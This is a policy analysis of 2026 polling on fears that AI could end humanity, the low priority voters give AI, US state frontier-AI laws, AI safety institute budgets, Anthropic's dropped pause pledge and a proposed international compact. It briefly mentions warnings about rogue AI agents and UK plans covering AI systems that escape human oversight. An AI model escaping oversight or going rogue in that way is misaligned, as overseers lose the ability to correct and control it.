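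### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development, pollsters published several results showing public concern about AI. About two-thirds of respondents saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings.

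The gap between YouGov's 43 percent from June 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent does not show that fear rose by 30 points. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with than a statement that AI will end the human race. It also interviewed people by telephone, and about 2 percent gave no opinion, compared with 13 percent in YouGov's first poll. Wording matters even in questions about technology in general. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41 percent were concerned.

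Answers to questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year changed much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent expected more good. In March the figures were 55 and 34 percent, according to Roser. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in another September survey, which covered 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew found 63 percent with a similar question in February. The Hugging Face incident, the disclosures that followed it and the executives' warnings all came between the earlier and later polls. Different organisations asked about AI's speed, so that comparison could hide a small change, but a large rise in alarm should have shown up in at least one of the two comparisons.

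The warnings may have affected fear of extinction without changing people's general view of AI. That would fit the earlier pattern, in which fear of extinction fell and recovered while general concern hardly moved. It would also mean this fear depends heavily on recent news, and so may fade again.

Pollsters ask about AI mostly when it is in the news, which makes this harder to judge. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. If pollsters ask about extinction mainly in the weeks after a scare, they will tend to record the peaks in concern and miss the troughs. YouGov's low figure from late 2024 is valuable partly because no great public alarm about AI preceded it. A similar poll in the spring of 2027 would test the renewal argument better than any of the September polls.

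CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent of respondents chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose having companies stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents harming it.

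Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, although 76 percent of Democrats and only 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent of respondents said the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Voters who worry about AI but trust neither party on it have little reason to let it decide their vote.

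### Worried voters with other priorities

Each month, Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list of answers. From March to September 2026, no more than 1 percent gave an answer in the category of computers and technology in any month. In four of those seven months, the share was below half a percent, or fewer than about six people in a sample the size of July's 1,200 (Gallup, 2026). In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration.

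Some people who answered "unemployment" may have been thinking of AI. Only 1 to 3 percent gave that answer in those months, so counting all of them would still have left AI in the low single digits.

Answers to Gallup's question can change quickly after a shock. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from less than half a percent in February 2026 to 5 percent in March and 8 percent in April. It fell to 3 percent by July and was back up to 7 percent in September. Mentions of AI showed no similar shift after the Hugging Face incident in July. The September interviews began on September 1, so they may have missed much of the reaction to the executives' warnings.

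*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked the same 3,008 registered voters about their fears of AI and their political priorities between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

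These figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it. Another 4 percent made AI a priority without expecting extinction, or about one in 18 of the remaining 73 percent. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

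Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They cite as evidence that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the court decision that had protected abortion rights. Overturning it was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If AI is similar, the issue could become much more important to voters very suddenly. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would cause this.

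Many of the 27 percent may also not have quite meant it, since some people will call almost any disaster likely when a pollster suggests it. In YouGov's earlier poll on threats to humanity, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out the human race, but 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion.

Others may believe it but think they can do nothing about it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried an Associated Press interview with a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. He did not know where AI would end up and thought he had no control over it. Fiske found a similar attitude towards nuclear war in the 1980s.

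AI also ranked behind more familiar issues before the November 2026 midterm elections. In Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation, the top issue for four years, was more important than ever a month before the vote. Data centres were an issue in several major races, but a candidate can oppose a data centre over electricity bills without mentioning the danger from the AI models it runs.

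Before the summer's incidents, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would be most important to voters. Of those surveyed, 93 percent chose inflation and 6 percent chose AI or data centres, which ranked ninth of the ten issues listed. These are guesses about voters, but they affect which bills politicians think are worth arguing over.

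Low salience does not prove that people think the danger is small. Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country today, and someone who expects AI to become catastrophic in ten years could reasonably name inflation. But low salience does limit the comparison with epidemics, because neglect follows panic and American voters have not yet panicked about AI in the sense of putting it ahead of their other problems. The public gives AI about as little priority as it gives infectious disease between pandemics. In Gallup's 2026 figures, mentions of cancer, diseases and viruses together never reached half a percent of responses, which is as low as the category that includes AI or slightly lower.

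## What concern about AI has produced in rules and money

The last premise of the renewal argument is that alarm about AI leads to commitments. Since 2023, governments and companies have produced a few laws, new public institutes, voluntary promises and many announcements, and some of these need much more attention than others to survive. A law stays in force until someone repeals or overrides it, while an institute needs money every year. A company can withdraw its promise at any time, and a proposed international agreement fails if governments lose interest before they finish it.

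### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The table draws on law firm summaries, including Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, Davis Polk and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
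|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish safety practices; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers; pay for an independent audit every year |
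| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, a $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. New York's legislature originally wanted penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to KnowTheTech's *New York's RAISE Act*.

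Once in force, these laws need little public attention. A developer must report a serious incident even in a year when no newspaper covers AI. But someone has to enforce the duty, and in Illinois only the attorney general can. An attorney general with other priorities could leave the law on the books but not enforce it.

The Illinois audits reduce this risk, because an outside auditor must check each large developer every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. New York is creating an office that will publish an annual report on AI safety and charge large developers fees. If the fees cover its costs, the office may depend less on yearly budget votes than the CDC's Ebola programmes did.

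### Where the laws came from

None of the three laws closely followed a frightening event. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). State senator Scott Wiener tried again with SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* dates to 7 January 2025, about a month after YouGov's lowest reading of Americans' fear that AI would end humanity.

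Wiener added the main safety rules that summer, when fear had partly recovered. A month earlier, a group of experts had published the final version of a report that emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged him to go ahead, and quotes a comment that it showed AI's rapid progress required policymakers to act quickly. So AI's continuing advance played a part, as the renewal argument predicts, but it did so by influencing a senator who already had a bill and knew what the governor would refuse to sign.

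New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with the legislature on amendments to bring the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's earlier *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described an annual independent audit that the final version lacks.

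Illinois then required an audit in its own law. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to Anintent, a website that cites NBC News. The Hugging Face incident came two months later. Prepared advocates who could copy and extend an existing text explain this sequence better than any shock does.

These laws also came unusually late, two to three years after the alarm of 2023, whereas the US government has mostly created agencies at the height of public concern or soon afterwards. This may be because about half of Americans remained more concerned than excited about AI throughout that period, so legislators may not have felt that the alarm had ended. However, the laws are weaker than the rules Barnett forecast, because they mostly let developers choose how to test their models.

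### Attempts to override the states

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the states' laws "essentially a national framework". A developer is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for Illinois and Texas.

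But the federal government could remove this framework. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order announcing a national policy of light regulation. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that the order might lead to federal opposition to the New York law. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has fought every attempt to do so since then.

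Congress has more power to override state AI laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override many of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also set federal rules on frontier-model safety, which a safety group considered too weak. A strict federal law could protect people better than three state laws, since it would cover the whole country, but a weak one would leave a three-year gap, which is long given how fast AI is advancing. The state laws can survive without the public's attention, but they need organised defenders who read draft bills.

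### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

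The American mission changed more. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, begins its list of the centre's areas of work with spreading the use of AI through the US economy and helping American AI abroad (NIST, 2026). The 2027 budget request, which Gates and Szakal (2026) presented in June in *NIST Budget Update*, refers to "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It also gives CAISI the lead in testing commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so some of the original work continues under a new justification. A safety office that also has to promote the industry may still be reluctant to publish alarming results.

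CAISI is also very small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Gates and Szakal give $11 million, and IFP, which wants a larger centre, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. The administration has asked for $28 million for CAISI for 2027 while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14 percent, a sign that the centre is a real priority. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

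In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law, making it harder for a future administration to close. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Congress would still have to vote the money each year, because authorisation only permits spending. The 2027 budget remains unsettled, and a stopgap government funding law runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

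Britain's institute has had more money and more certainty. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year until 2030, down from £66 million, to maintain its current operations. The department reserved the right to move money between programmes.

A year later the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If it spreads this over the three financial years to March 2030, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had put governments under pressure. A shock does seem to have mattered here, unlike in the American states, although the government already had an institute to fund.

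The same package included £295 million for other security measures. Most of that pays for AI that detects biological threats or strengthens cyber defences. OpenAI and Anthropic are also supporting the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These measures may be sensible, but they do little to make frontier models themselves easier to control.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

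Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when political concern was high. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each required. Under the policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

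Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and its appendix contains commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July.

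A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair reply to the charge that the company broke a contract, but it also means that the pledge was weakest in a close race between companies with increasingly dangerous models, which is when people would most want it to hold.

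Anthropic changed its pledge a month after Amodei described the lull in political concern. But most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, and their concern did not protect the pledge. Competition explains the change more directly, and it would have been a factor even if the public had paid more attention, unless that attention had led to rules that also bound Anthropic's rivals.

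Part of the policy did become more durable. GovAI says that company frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic must now publish a framework, and New York will require it to follow the one it publishes. But neither state requires the pause, since neither specifies when a developer must stop training a model.

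### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes to conclude this "Manchester Compact" in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

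The compact is still a proposal, with no text for governments to sign and no penalties. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact needs both the United States and China. It takes up the same subject as the Bletchley declaration, which later summits moved away from as their hosts changed. The G20 presidency also changes every year, so the compact could lose focus in the same way. It could also stall after adoption, like the pandemic treaty, which governments adopted in 2025 and still cannot ratify.

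Burnham spoke a few days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably assisted. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports a warning from the AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems. Burnham had asked the institute to publish this advice. Britain founded the institute during the alarm of 2023, and three years later it gave a different prime minister reasons to worry. Commitment can thus renew attention, while the renewal argument describes only the reverse.

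Britain's domestic plans are also unfinished. In October the government promised to explore whether a cybersecurity bill should cover AI systems that escape human oversight, and how organisations could report near misses (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). It intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks take years, Britain could spend the present period of alarm waiting for other countries to agree.

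### What was reversed

Several commitments from 2023 were later weakened or dropped. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The American institute took on a more commercial mission, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Britain planned to cut its institute's budget by about 9 percent, though new funding more than offsets the cut.

These reversals fit the lull in political concern, but other causes explain most of them at least as well. A new president revoked the order and changed the institute's mission, much as American climate funding has depended on the party in power. Anthropic's stated reason was competition. Unlike after Ebola, there was no large sum of emergency money to expire, because governments had never spent much on AI safety.

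The state laws have so far survived both the lull and the federal pressure. New York and Illinois added laws while the White House was trying to discourage such laws. This is good evidence that some commitments can outlast the alarm that produced them, although two of the three laws have not yet taken effect and no developer has been audited under the Illinois law.

### Small budgets and a growing need

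Public budgets give a rough idea of how little money goes to AI safety. Britain plans to give its institute £240 million over four years, compared with £1.6 billion for AI from UKRI, the national research funding body, over the same period (UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*). The UKRI figure is almost seven times as large, or more than four times if the institute also spends all of its extra £120 million by 2030. In the United States, a $5 billion pledge for AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*) is about 500 times CAISI's appropriation for 2026. Even spread over ten years, the pledge would provide about 50 times that appropriation each year.

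These figures exclude company spending on safety and development, and some of the research money may pay for safety work, so the comparison is good only for orders of magnitude. A testing centre also doesn't need as much money as the industry it tests. But if safety spending grows more slowly than capability spending, as in the earlier example, a safety budget can become inadequate even if nobody cuts it.

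Laws can keep up with AI's growth more easily than budgets can, because a duty to report incidents applies to each new model without another vote. But a law's definitions can go out of date. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some will fall below that threshold, and legislators will have to return to the issue to change it.
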